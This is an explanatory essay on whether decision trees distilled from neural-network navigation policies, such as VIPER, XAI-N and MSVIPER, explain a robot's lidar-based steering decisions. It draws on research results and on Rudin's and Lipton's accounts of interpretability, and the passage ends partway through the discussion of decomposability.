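# What counts as an explanation of a robot's navigation decisions, and whether decision trees over sensor inputs provide one

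## How a robot steers by its sensors and what a decision tree is

A mobile robot that drives among furniture and people has to choose how fast to go and which way to turn several times a second. The rule that makes this choice, called a policy or controller, takes what the robot currently senses as input and outputs its next action. Engineers can write this rule by hand, but many now train a neural network instead, which often drives better but is much harder to understand. Some then replace the network with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on sensor readings, and call the resulting robot explainable.

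Whether the robot is explainable depends partly on how these controllers work and partly on what people want when they ask a robot why it did something.

### One turn of the control loop

The usual sensor for this kind of driving is lidar, which uses a laser to measure the distance to obstacles in many directions. One sweep of a flat lidar gives a list of distances, one per direction. ROS's *LaserScan*, a common software format for such a sweep, records the sweep's start and end angles, with zero pointing straight ahead.

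*Immersive Explainability* (De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated robot with few enough inputs to follow by hand. Its lidar casts 360 rays in a full circle. Software groups the rays into 15 sectors, keeps only the shortest distance in each, and adds two numbers for the distance and direction of the goal. The policy takes these 17 numbers, each called a feature, as input and computes a forward speed and a turning speed. The wheels carry out the command, and the lidar sweeps again from the robot's new position.

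If a chair stands 1.2 metres away, a little to the right, the feature for that sector is 1.2, even if neighbouring rays miss the chair and hit something behind it. The 17 numbers don't identify the object as a chair.

In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) simulated a lidar-guided robot that repeats this loop every tenth of a second, in runs of up to 512 steps. At its top speed of 3 metres per second, it travels 30 centimetres between decisions. A "navigation decision" in the engineer's sense is therefore very small, and someone who asks why the robot went round the left side of the table is asking about dozens of them.

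Engineers choose the features, and their choices vary. Jestel and colleagues gave their network 1,200 separate distances, along with the goal's direction and distance, the robot's speed and its last command. *XAI-N* (Roth, Liang and Manocha, 2021), a system that steered a real robot with a decision tree, turned 512 distances into a grid of floor patches, each either occupied or free, and ended up with 213 features. The choice matters for explanation because a tree can only test the features it has, so a tree with no feature that represents people cannot test for them.

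### How a network learns to steer

The training method is reinforcement learning, which Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots*, describe as trial and error with feedback from the environment. Training nearly always takes place in simulation. The network starts with arbitrary weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and drives badly. After each action, a formula written by the engineers calculates a score called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make actions with better consequences more likely, and the robot tries again.

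De Heuvel and colleagues gave +20 for reaching the goal and −20 for a collision. They took off 0.001 for each step that passed, and another 0.001 whenever the nearest obstacle was closer than 40 centimetres. Jerky movement cost a little too. Training aims at the total over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and γ, the discount factor, is a little below 1. Jestel and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away, or ten seconds of driving, counts a little more than a third as much as an immediate one. Because future rewards count, a network can learn to brake well before a collision, even though the penalty comes only on impact.

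Each of Jestel and colleagues' training runs lasted 100 million steps, or about 116 days of simulated driving, spread over 4,096 simulations running side by side. A conventional controller matched the trained policies at 1 metre per second but did worse than them at 2 metres per second, where its success rate fell to 24.9% because it had not learned to adapt its speed to its surroundings.

Training produces a set of weights, and nobody writes down a rule such as "if something is close on the right, turn left". De Heuvel and colleagues' network has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units between its 17 inputs and two outputs. That makes 17×256 + 256×128 + 128×64 + 64×2 = 45,440 weights, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI. In the most common design, each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive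 and zero if it isn't. The next layer does the same with the first layer's 256 results, and so on to the end.

Anyone with the network's weights and the 17 features can redo the arithmetic and get exactly the left turn that the robot made. But thousands of weights contribute to that turn, the same weights contribute to right turns and emergency stops, and no single weight means "obstacle on the right". Redoing the arithmetic therefore doesn't show what in the room accounts for the turn. Roth and colleagues also object, on practical grounds, that engineers can't easily predict where such a policy will fail without running it, or correct it without retraining it.

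### The parts of a decision tree

A decision tree can take the same features as the network and produce the same kinds of action, but it tests one feature at a time. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for making trees for teams of agents, describes a tree as a model that repeatedly splits the space of possible inputs, each time on one feature at one cutoff value. A typical test might be whether the distance in sector 4 is below 0.8 metres.

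A toy case shows all the parts. Take a robot with five sectors ahead of it, numbered 1 to 5, each of them either clear or blocked. The robot can drive forward or stop, and its tree looks like this:

```
sector 1 blocked?  -- yes -->  stop
      | no
sector 2 blocked?  -- yes -->  stop
      | no
sector 3 blocked?  -- yes -->  stop
      | no
sector 4 blocked?  -- yes -->  stop
      | no
sector 5 blocked?  -- yes -->  stop
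      | no
drive forward
```

Any point in the tree is a node. This tree has 11 nodes, of which five are tests and six are leaves, the end points that name an action. Five of the six leaves name the same action. (When every test has two outcomes, a tree always has one more leaf than it has tests.) A path is the series of tests from the top down to a leaf. For example, the path "sector 1 clear, sector 2 clear, sector 3 blocked" ends at "stop" without testing sectors 4 and 5.

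Five sectors with two states each make 32 possible situations, and each situation leads to exactly one leaf. Sixteen of them end at the first "stop", eight at the second, and four, two and one at the next three. The robot drives only in the one remaining situation. Trees are attractive because an engineer can print the short list of tests that led to any action the robot takes. Whether such a list is the reason for the action is disputed.

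Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and counted 88 that try to express a policy in a form people can read. Decision trees were the most common form. Trees that steer real robots are much bigger than the toy example, and their leaves include turns as well as stops.

### What people ask when they ask "why?"

If the five-sector robot is rolling down a corridor and stops in front of a box, an onlooker could want to know at least four things.

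The simplest question is why the robot stopped. An onlooker might instead ask why it stopped rather than doing something else, and then the answer depends on the alternative. The answer to "Why didn't it drive forward?" involves the box. If the question is "Why didn't it steer round?", the answer is that no leaf of this tree contains a turn, so the robot would not have steered round anything. Saulières writes the general form as a question about why the agent took action *a* rather than *a′*, and describes methods that answer it by finding a similar situation in which the agent would have taken *a′*.

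An onlooker may also wonder why the robot came down this corridor at all. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) mentions work on explaining why a robot took one path over another. The policy may not contain the answer. In one version of Jestel and colleagues' system, a separate route planner works out a path on a map and gives the policy the directions of the next five half-metre stretches. Adding the planner raised the success rate from 90.2% to 98.9%. In this version the planner chooses the corridor, so someone could understand the policy completely without learning why the robot was there.

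The last question is why the engineers trained the robot to behave like this, and the answer is the reward they set. De Heuvel and colleagues' robot had a reason, in a sense, to keep its distance from table legs, because they subtracted 0.001 from its reward for every step it spent within 40 centimetres of one. That number isn't in the finished network and wouldn't be in a tree that copied it. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who split "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". A list of tests looks like an answer to "how come?", but the answer to "what for?" depends on what the engineers rewarded.

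Designers of robots that explain themselves have mostly aimed at the first two of these four questions. The system in *WHY* (2017), for example, can answer a human walking companion who asks why the robot did that, why it didn't do something else, and how sure it is. This focus fits poorly with some evidence on what people would actually ask. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues showed 100 people videos and written accounts of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. Only 9.8% were why-questions, even though the instructions asked for questions that would make the robot explain its behaviour. Among the why-questions, 87 asked why the robot did something, 33 asked why it hadn't taken a named alternative, and 23 asked about the order of its actions, which is probably the nearest household equivalent of a question about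 a route.

The participants also rated how important each question was. Why-questions ranked second from the bottom, and questions about what the robot would do if something went wrong and how it makes sure that it acts correctly ranked highest. The questions were about robots that cook and tidy, so the proportions may not carry over to a robot that mostly drives. Still, "what would you do if a child ran out?" is a natural question for a driving robot, and explaining why it just turned left doesn't answer it.

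Explaining one decision is different from understanding the whole policy. Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. Trees belong to the last group because a tree sets out the entire policy, and the explanation of any single action can be read from it. In the toy example, explaining one stop means reading one path of at most five tests, while understanding the policy means knowing what the robot will do in all 32 situations. That is easy here because the policy amounts to "drive only if every sector is clear". But no single node contains that rule. A reader has to work it out from all 11 nodes, and with several hundred it is far from obvious that anyone could. A person can get a correct explanation of every decision they ask about and still be unable to predict what the robot will do next.

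(Robotics also has a notion of "legible motion", which Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, define as movement that reveals the robot's goal to someone watching, and which is a different matter from a controller whose rules a person can read.)

Writers disagree about what an explanation must achieve, and four views matter for navigation trees. Some hold that a controller people can read needs no further explanation, and Milani and colleagues give the usual reason for counting small trees as readable, which is that a person can contemplate the whole tree at once. Others hold that an explanation must include what would have changed the action, so an account of the halt in the corridor has to include what would have kept the robot moving. A third group wants reasons the listener can use. For most listeners that probably means objects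 and aims, since almost everyone de Heuvel and colleagues asked about their robot's rules answered in terms of the things around it. A fourth group would judge a tree by what it lets people check, such as whether any of its leaves would keep the robot standing still in front of an obstacle that will never move.

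## How navigation trees are made from neural networks, and how closely they match them

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights a little at a time, but an ordinary decision tree can't be adjusted so gradually. Changing which patch of floor a node tests may make the robot suddenly turn left where it used to drive straight. Roth and colleagues say that training a tree directly in a complex environment is often too slow or too difficult. Engineers usually get around this by training an expert network first and then fitting a tree to its choices, a method called distillation.

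### Copying a network with VIPER

XAI-N and its successor MSVIPER both build on an algorithm called VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It starts from a finished expert network and works in rounds:

1. In the first round the expert steers through a batch of simulated runs, and the software records every situation that comes up. In later rounds the newest tree steers instead.
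2. The software feeds each recorded situation to the expert and notes which action it picks, even if the tree was steering and did something else. These pairs of situation and action join the pool from earlier rounds.
3. From the pool, the software draws a training set in which situations where a mistake would be costly turn up more often.
4. It fits a new tree to that training set, and the next round begins.
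5. After the last round, it tests all the trees and keeps the one that earns the most reward.

The weighting in the third step comes from estimates of future reward. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the robot takes action *a* in situation *s* and the expert steers from then on. V(s) is the total to expect if the expert chooses this action too. The weight of a situation is the gap between the expert's choice and the worst available action:

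w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

VIPER draws each situation for the training set with a probability proportional to w(s). Suppose that in the middle of an empty hall the expert can expect a total reward of 10, and the worst action would lower this to 9.8. The weight is 0.2. Beside a table leg the expert can also expect 10, but the worst action causes a collision and lowers the total to −10. The weight there is 20, so VIPER is 100 times as likely to draw a situation recorded beside the table leg as one recorded in the hall.

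Some training methods, including the one behind XAI-N's expert, produce networks that give a probability for each action but no Q. For these networks, Bastani and colleagues replace Q with the logarithm of the action's probability. The weight then depends on how improbable the network makes its least likely action, which is only a proxy for how bad a mistake would be.

To fit the tree, VIPER uses CART, a standard algorithm from 1984. CART tries the features and possible cutoffs and picks the test that best separates the recorded situations by action. Say the expert turned left in 500 of 1,000 situations and drove straight in the other 500. A test on the patch directly ahead might send 450 of the left turns one way and 480 of the straight drives the other, while a test on a patch far to the side might produce two groups that are each still about half left turns. CART would choose the first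 test and then search again within each group, stopping when a group contains only one action or the tree reaches a size limit. Because CART picks tests by how well they separate the actions, it doesn't favour tests that a person would find natural.

The weighting makes trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAGGER, an older method that also collects data by running the learner but counts all mistakes alike. On the video game Pong, DAGGER needed a tree of 7,967 nodes for a perfect score and VIPER needed 769. (The Pong expert worked from screen images, while the tree received a handful of numbers such as the ball's position and speed. A copy doesn't have to have the same inputs as the original.)

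The size of tree needed also depends on the task. Bastani and colleagues found that three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. Their tree for the "half-cheetah", a simulated running machine, had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) capped its trees at 1,024 leaves. These trees did about as well as their experts on most tasks but much worse on the half-cheetah and a walking machine, probably because they needed more leaves. On a lunar-landing game, the tree did much better than its expert. The suggested reason is that the expert had fitted its training too closely and the simpler copy generalised better.

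### XAI-N from lidar to tree

Roth and colleagues trained XAI-N's expert in a series of increasingly difficult simulated scenes. The reward favoured smooth movement and progress towards the goal, and penalised collisions and closeness to obstacles. The robot was a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled vehicle.

The lidar measures 512 distances across 240 degrees, centred on straight ahead. Software converts them into a fan-shaped floor grid of 70 patches, with 10 columns, each 24 degrees wide, and 7 rows. The rows begin 10 centimetres from the robot's centre. The nearest three are 20 centimetres deep, the fourth is 30, and the last three are a metre each, so the grid ends 4 metres out. The policy receives 213 features: 210 from the current grid and the two before it, two for the position of the goal, and one for the robot's previous action. A tree can detect movement from these features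 only by testing the same patch at more than one time step.

The robot has six actions: drive straight, drive forward and left, drive forward and right, rotate left, rotate right, and stay still.

To show how their method could address oscillation, Roth and colleagues chose a tree that still made the robot swing from side to side a great deal. They tested the tree and the network it came from in an obstacle layout that wasn't used to train either, then repaired the tree and tested it again.

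| Controller | Reward per step | Runs with a crash | Runs with oscillation | Average length of oscillation | Average path in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert network | 0.226 | 0% | 100% | 8.07 m | 9.94 m |
| Extracted tree | −0.276 | 67% | 95% | 1.73 m | 8.18 m |
| Repaired tree | 0.241 | 4% | 6% | 1.33 m | 8.29 m |

The expert never crashed, but it oscillated in every run. The tree copied from it crashed in two runs out of three. After the repair, the tree crashed in 4% of runs, oscillated in 6%, and earned slightly more reward per step than the expert. None of the three controllers froze.

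Roth and colleagues point out that extraction alone cut the length of oscillation from 8.07 metres to 1.73. Part of that drop may come from crashes, since a crash ends the run and leaves less time to oscillate. The extracted tree's average path was also short, but that average covers only runs that reached the goal, which were at most a third of the total and may have been the easy ones. The results for the repaired tree, in the last row of the table, are better evidence because it seldom crashed.

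### How the repairs work

To repair oscillation, the software first runs the tree in simulation, here 20 times, keeping a list of the last five situations and actions. Whenever the list shows the robot swinging from side to side, the software marks the leaves that chose those actions. In the general version, it then splits each marked leaf with a new test that separates the situations with oscillation from those without, and gives the first group a slower action. In the reported experiment, Roth and colleagues used a setting that gives the slower action to the whole leaf. They added four slower versions of the existing turns and rotations. The procedure changed 11 nodes.

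Surprisingly, a fix for oscillation got rid of nearly all the crashes. Roth and colleagues don't explain why, but lower speed is a likely reason, because a robot that moves less between decisions has more chances to correct a bad one before it hits something.

The software can find leaves that may cause freezing by searching the tree, without running a simulation. It looks for leaves whose action is "stay still" and whose features describe obstacles that aren't moving, because a robot that stops for a motionless obstacle may never start again. It then replaces "stay still" with a left rotation if most of the obstacles are on the right, and with a right rotation otherwise.

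A leaf covers many situations because the path to it fixes only some features. The same leaf may apply both when a box blocks the way and when a pedestrian is crossing. The procedure counts such a leaf as motionless, and the repair changes what the robot does in both cases. Roth and colleagues tried the procedure on a tree of 621 nodes, 311 of them leaves, with which the robot froze in 28% of runs. The software changed 30 nodes, and the robot stopped freezing.

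The third repair is for a robot that follows a person around a simulated warehouse and sometimes gets in the way. The software again looks for leaves with motionless obstacles, but now it marks every action without forward movement. If the columns straight ahead are clear for a set distance, the leaf's new action is to drive forward. Otherwise, the robot rotates away from the side with more obstacles. The rule sends the robot towards open space without identifying the person, on the assumption that moving there usually takes it out of the way.

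This repair changed 381 of the tree's 1,559 nodes, 151 to driving forward and 230 to rotating. The tree has 780 leaves, so the software rewrote almost half of the robot's decisions. The repair eliminated blocking, which was already rare at an average of 0.7%, but lengthened the average path by 83%, from 9.45 to 17.3. Roth and colleagues accept the longer path to avoid obstructing people, but say it would be undesirable in ordinary navigation.

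Each of the three repairs was made to a different tree, so these results don't show that all three can be combined in one tree. For instance, rotating on the spot to avoid freezing could bring back some of the oscillation.

### Smaller trees from more varied scenes

In *MSVIPER*, Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022) kept the same 213 features for indoor driving but trained the trees on recordings of the expert in several simulated environments, of different kinds and difficulty. They compared these trees with trees made from a single environment. Depth in this table is the number of tests on the longest path.

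| Task | Controller | Reward per step | Nodes | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | Expert network | 0.29 | – | – |
| | Tree from one environment | 0.23 | 2,651 | 25 |
| | MSVIPER tree | 0.30 | 411 | 16 |
| Finding and following a person | Expert network | 0.464 | – | – |
| | Tree from one environment | 0.097 | 2,073 | 22 |
| | MSVIPER tree | 0.19 | 1,681 | 20 |

For avoiding obstacles, MSVIPER's tree earns as much reward as the expert network and is less than a sixth of the size of the other tree. In the second, harder task, the robot has to leave a room, find a person in a warehouse full of boxes and stay with them. With the same method and sensors, the tree for this task earns only 41% of the expert's reward, although it has four times as many nodes as the tree for avoiding obstacles.

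The number of recorded situations also affects the tree's size. A tree fitted to 5,000 of them had 319 nodes, and one fitted to 30,000 had 1,429. Roth and colleagues found that larger samples gave trees that copied the expert more closely, so engineers who want a closer copy generally have to accept a bigger tree. The researchers cut freezing from 100% of trials to 5% by changing 12 nodes in the smaller tree, and cut oscillation from 96% to 6% by changing 11 in the larger one.

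Outdoors, a tree of only 17 nodes (eight tests and nine leaves) drove a Clearpath Husky, a larger vehicle, across uneven ground about as well as the expert did. The tree ignored nearly all of the more than 900 numbers in the robot's input and could use at most nine of the 15 available actions. Changing one node reduced a measure of vibration from 0.53 to 0.48, and changing two reduced oscillation from 0.092 to 0.076. This is the only tree from either system that most people could take in at a glance, and its task involved no obstacles.

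Real people took part in the indoor tests only as moving obstacles. Neither the XAI-N paper nor the MSVIPER paper, including its appendix, reports a test in which anyone had to read a tree or use one to predict what the robot would do. Roth and colleagues cite a 1987 article on simplifying decision trees for the claim that smaller trees are easier to understand.

### Why the copy may have crashed when the original didn't

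Roth and colleagues attribute the crashes of the extracted XAI-N tree to "imperfect imitation". That is surely right but too general, because every distilled tree is an imperfect imitation and many of them work well. The way the two systems collect their data suggests a more specific cause.

In VIPER, the tree steers during data collection from the second round on. The XAI-N paper instead describes running the expert, pooling the recorded situations, drawing several training sets from the pool, fitting a tree to each and keeping the best. The step-by-step listing in the MSVIPER paper explicitly has the expert steer in every round, and the accompanying text says that the software draws situation-action pairs at random from the pool. As described, both systems leave out the parts of VIPER that deal with rare and dangerous situations, namely steering by the tree during data collection and extra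 weight for cases where mistakes are serious.

An expert that never crashes probably seldom comes close to crashing, so its records will contain many examples of driving past a table at a comfortable distance and few of what to do when heading for a table leg 15 centimetres away. A tree fitted to those records may make a small mistake and end up beside the table leg, a situation its training data barely covered. Roth and colleagues call situations like this "critical states" in the appendix to MSVIPER. Their mathematical argument for using varied scenes assumes that a tree fails in such states only if the training data lacked them. They also acknowledge that the situations the tree meets when it drives may not match those in the training data.

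Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, set out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a run and ε the share of steps at which the copy errs in situations from the expert's own runs. If each step can cost at most 1, the extra cost of using the copy can be as high as

T² × ε

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100, which is equivalent to failing at every step of the run. One mistake near the start can make the later steps fail too, because they take place in situations that the training data didn't cover.

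In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, Li and colleagues compared standard VIPER with a version in which only the expert ever controls the paddle. With both limited to small trees, standard VIPER scored 21.0 and the other version scored −7.6.

It is therefore plausible that XAI-N's tree crashed because it was trained only on the expert's driving, but this is an inference. Roth and colleagues didn't compare the two ways of collecting data, and they say that XAI-N uses VIPER, so their description may leave out steps that the software carried out. MSVIPER also records only the expert, yet its tree for avoiding obstacles did as well as the network. Li and colleagues' own method also uses only the expert's runs, but it takes account of how good or bad every possible action is, and in Pong it did about as well as standard VIPER. Training on the expert alone makes crashes more likely but not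 inevitable. Fitting a second XAI-N tree to the same expert, with the tree steering from the second round on, would largely settle whether the training data caused the crashes.

### Trees that steer and trees that describe

XAI-N and MSVIPER make replacement trees, which control the robot in place of the network. Engineers can also leave the network in control and use the tree only to describe it, which makes it a surrogate tree. The same algorithm can produce both kinds, and they can look identical, but they need to match the network for different reasons.

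The usual measure of the match is fidelity, the share of situations in which the tree picks the same action as the network. For a replacement tree, fidelity is only a means to an end. What matters is how well the tree drives, and sometimes it should disagree with the network. XAI-N's repaired tree is better than its expert partly because it doesn't copy the oscillation. If someone asks which tests led to the robot's last turn, the path through a replacement tree is a correct answer whatever the fidelity, because the robot ran those tests. (Whether it is also a good explanation is another matter.)

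If a robot makes ten decisions a second, a surrogate tree with 95% fidelity predicts the wrong action about once every two seconds. Most driving consists of easy situations, so a tree can have high average fidelity and still be wrong about many of the near-misses that people are most likely to ask about. Even when the tree predicts the right action, it may do so by testing features that had little influence on the network.

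High fidelity doesn't guarantee good driving either. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example that translates easily into a corridor. A robot starts in the middle, with a large reward behind a door near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The expert goes left and turns through the door. A copy that always goes left agrees with the expert at every step except the one at the door, so it has high fidelity but gets no reward. Another copy always goes right and collects nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the expert almost everywhere.

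The Pong experiments also show that a tree can play well without closely matching the network. Besides the scores, Li and colleagues measured how much the situations that arose under each tree differed from those under the expert network. Standard VIPER's tree had a perfect score but a difference of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for the tree from their own method. Both trees could replace the network, but VIPER's would be a worse guide to how the network plays. A version of VIPER trained only on the expert's data stayed about as close to the expert as their own tree did, but it lost badly.

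Li and colleagues also used trees to describe a network that drives a car in a simulator, with 64 laser beams covering the 180 degrees ahead. They fitted trees to 200,000 recorded situations and marked the five beams that mattered most to a tree at each moment. A tree made by plain copying and one made by their method described the same network differently. Both focused on pedestrians and kerbs, but only the second concentrated on obstacles in front of the car. Li and colleagues call the second description more meaningful, and it does sound like a more sensible way to drive, but a surrogate tree has to match the network, which might not drive that way. Finding out which description is right would require altering the readings of those beams and seeing whether the network's action changes.

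The XAI-N and MSVIPER papers judge their trees by reward and by faults such as crashing, and don't report how often tree and network choose the same action. That is reasonable because the trees are meant to replace the networks, but it means we can learn little about the networks from them. A tree can also have faults that the original network didn't. Bastani and colleagues found one in a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong. The tree had a perfect score in testing, but a formal check found a starting position from which it could miss the ball.

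### Trees trained without an expert to copy

If the tree is going to steer the robot, copying a network may be an indirect way to get a good one. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a simulated three-lane road. Two lanes have potholes. The third has none but gives 10% less reward per unit of distance. An expert with no size limit can learn where every pothole is and weave between the two higher-reward lanes. A small tree can't store all those positions, so it hits potholes if it tries to copy the weaving. It would do better to stay in the third lane, but the expert has no reason to demonstrate that.

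The CUSTARD method produces a decision tree through ordinary reinforcement learning by changing the task. At each turn, the network can either take a real action or request a test, such as whether a certain feature is above a certain value. Each test carries a small penalty. The network receives only the results of the tests it has requested since its last real action, never the sensor readings. The policy it learns is therefore already a decision tree, and software can write the tree out by following both possible results of every test. The resulting tree matches the network's policy exactly.

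On the pothole road, CUSTARD's trees consistently got higher rewards than VIPER's when depth was limited. In a task where making some items requires other items, both methods found perfect policies, but CUSTARD's trees were about four tests deep and VIPER's about six. CUSTARD's penalty on tests explains the difference, since VIPER copies whatever complications the expert has.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, build decision trees without a neural network. They write the problem as a large set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. Some unknowns represent the feature and cutoff tested at each node and the action assigned to each leaf. Others represent how often each action would occur in each situation. A standard solver then searches for the values that give the highest total reward. If it finishes,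 it also proves that no other tree of that size does better.

They tried this on 13 small problems with trees at most three tests deep, so each tree had at most seven tests and eight leaves. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best possible policy of any size, the trees scored close to 1 on eight of the problems. In one of these, a simple navigation task, a robot crosses a block of 5 × 5 × 5 cells and may be lost in any of them. A tree that copied the best policy exactly needed 68 tests, but a tree with seven did equally well. A small tree can therefore perform well if the method looks for the best small tree from the start.

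VIPER did just as well on that task, but on a larger one, in which the agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, it scored 0.19, against 0.68 for the directly trained tree. Vos and Verwer traced the paths and found that VIPER had used some of its few leaves on the right-hand side of the lake, where the expert often went but the small tree never did. That left too few leaves to avoid the holes on the side where the tree actually walked. VIPER lets the tree steer during data collection, but that wasn't enough here, because the expert's labels still came from a route that the tree couldn't follow.

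The direct method scales poorly because the solver needs a complete list of situations and the probability of every change from one to another. The largest problem, tic-tac-toe, had 2,424 situations, and after two hours the solver's tree was still worse than VIPER's. XAI-N's 210 patch features alone allow 2²¹⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶³. Most could never occur in a real room, but the rest would still be too many to list.

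*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by splitting it into repeated smaller ones. It calculates how much future reward each situation offers under the current tree, holds those values fixed while it searches for a better tree, and then repeats the process. This made it possible to try problems with up to 7,958 situations. With an hour each, SPOT beat Vos and Verwer's method on five of nine problems and lost on four. It did better on some of the large problems when it started from a tree that the older method had found in five minutes. On one with 4,093 situations, SPOT scored about zero without this head start and 0.64 with it, against 0.05 for the older method after a full hour. On the largest, every version scored about zero. SPOT extends the direct method to larger problems, but it still needs the full list of situations, and a lidar grid has far too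 many for it to handle.

CUSTARD needs only a simulator, which makes it the more natural candidate for a robot, but Topin and colleagues tested it on tasks with no more than ten features. Vos and Verwer describe a 2020 project on autonomous driving tasks in which Likmeta and colleagues fixed the shape of the tree and the feature that each node tests, and left only the remaining numbers, such as the cutoffs, to training. Training can't add a useful test that the designers didn't think of, but a person has chosen every feature the tree tests, which isn't true of any tree that CART fits to a network.

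## The view that a controller people can read needs no further explanation

Roth and colleagues call decision trees inherently interpretable, which implies that they need no explanation afterwards. The best-known defence of this idea comes from outside robotics. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) discusses software that influences bail, loans and medical treatment. She argues that its makers should build models people can follow instead of attaching explanations to models nobody can follow.

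### Why an added explanation may be wrong

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of what the first one does. In robotics, a surrogate tree that imitates a neural network is an explanation in this sense. If the tree matched the network in every situation, engineers could steer the robot with the tree and discard the network. Otherwise, the tree misdescribes the network in some situations, and a reader usually can't tell which.

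A model that reproduces another model's outputs can still give a wrong explanation of them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that doesn't. A surrogate tree could mislead in the same way. If most of the narrow corridors in the recordings had people in them, the tree might predict when the network slows down by testing for walls, even though the network was reacting to the people.

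A readable model that makes the decisions itself avoids both problems. Rudin presents a list of three rules, found by a learning algorithm, for the task that COMPAS performs. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Anyone can read the rule that led the list to flag a defendant, and can do the same for a decision made by a replacement tree.

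Rudin's argument works well against surrogate models, but it doesn't rule out every explanation of a network. The statement "this network always stops when all five sectors are blocked" could be exactly true without being a substitute for the network.

### Whether readability costs performance

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models perform worse than opaque ones, at least for data with meaningful features, although many engineers accept opaque models because they expect this trade-off. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped her team far more, because it exposed mistakes in the data that they could correct. XAI-N's repairs are roughly similar, because a tree has separate leaves to correct, but software found the faulty leaves and no person had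 to read the tree.

She also offers a hypothesis about why we should expect good simple models to exist. If very different models do about equally well on a task, the set of good models is probably large, and a large set probably includes a simple one. This seems plausible for robot navigation, where passing a table on the left is often as good as passing it on the right.

Lidar readings may not be the kind of data she has in mind. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish tables, in which each feature means something by itself (age, number of past strokes), from raw data such as the pixels of an image. They recommend small trees for tables. For images, they doubt that using few inputs helps, and ask whether anyone would call a model interpretable because it looked at only a few pixels. XAI-N's floor patches fall between the two. "Something is 50 centimetres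 ahead" means something by itself, but a patch three metres away and off to one side is more like a pixel.

Rudin and colleagues also say that a readable model doesn't necessarily create trust. It lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may decide not to. The XAI-N tree that crashed in two out of three runs was as readable as the repaired one.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

This view assumes we can tell which models are readable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) criticizes researchers for calling models interpretable without saying what they mean, and distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

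A model is *simulatable* if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. The five-sector tree easily meets both conditions. Lipton points out that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of its paths, so a tree can be easy to work through for one decision but hard to take in as a whole. MSVIPER's tree for avoiding obstacles has 411 nodes, too many for anyone to keep in mind, but no path is longer than 16 tests. At one test a second, a person could work out any single action within 16 seconds. De Heuvel and colleagues' network needs 45,440 multiplications for one action, which would take more than 12 hours at the same rate.

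Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, write each policy out as a plain program and take two separate measurements. They use its running time per decision as a stand-in for the effort of working out one action, and its size in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole program. Other researchers limit the depth of their trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, does this to keep its trees simulatable. A limit of four tests per path allows at most 16 leaves, but a limit of 16, the depth of MSVIPER's tree, allows up to 65,536, so it does very little to restrict the tree's total size.

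*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. Lipton's example is a node that stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. The test "Is sector 3 blocked?" is just as clear if the reader knows how close an object must be for the software to count the sector as blocked. The leaves make less sense by themselves, because their full meaning includes the path above them. For example, the third "stop" in the toy tree applies only if sectors 1 and 2 are clear.

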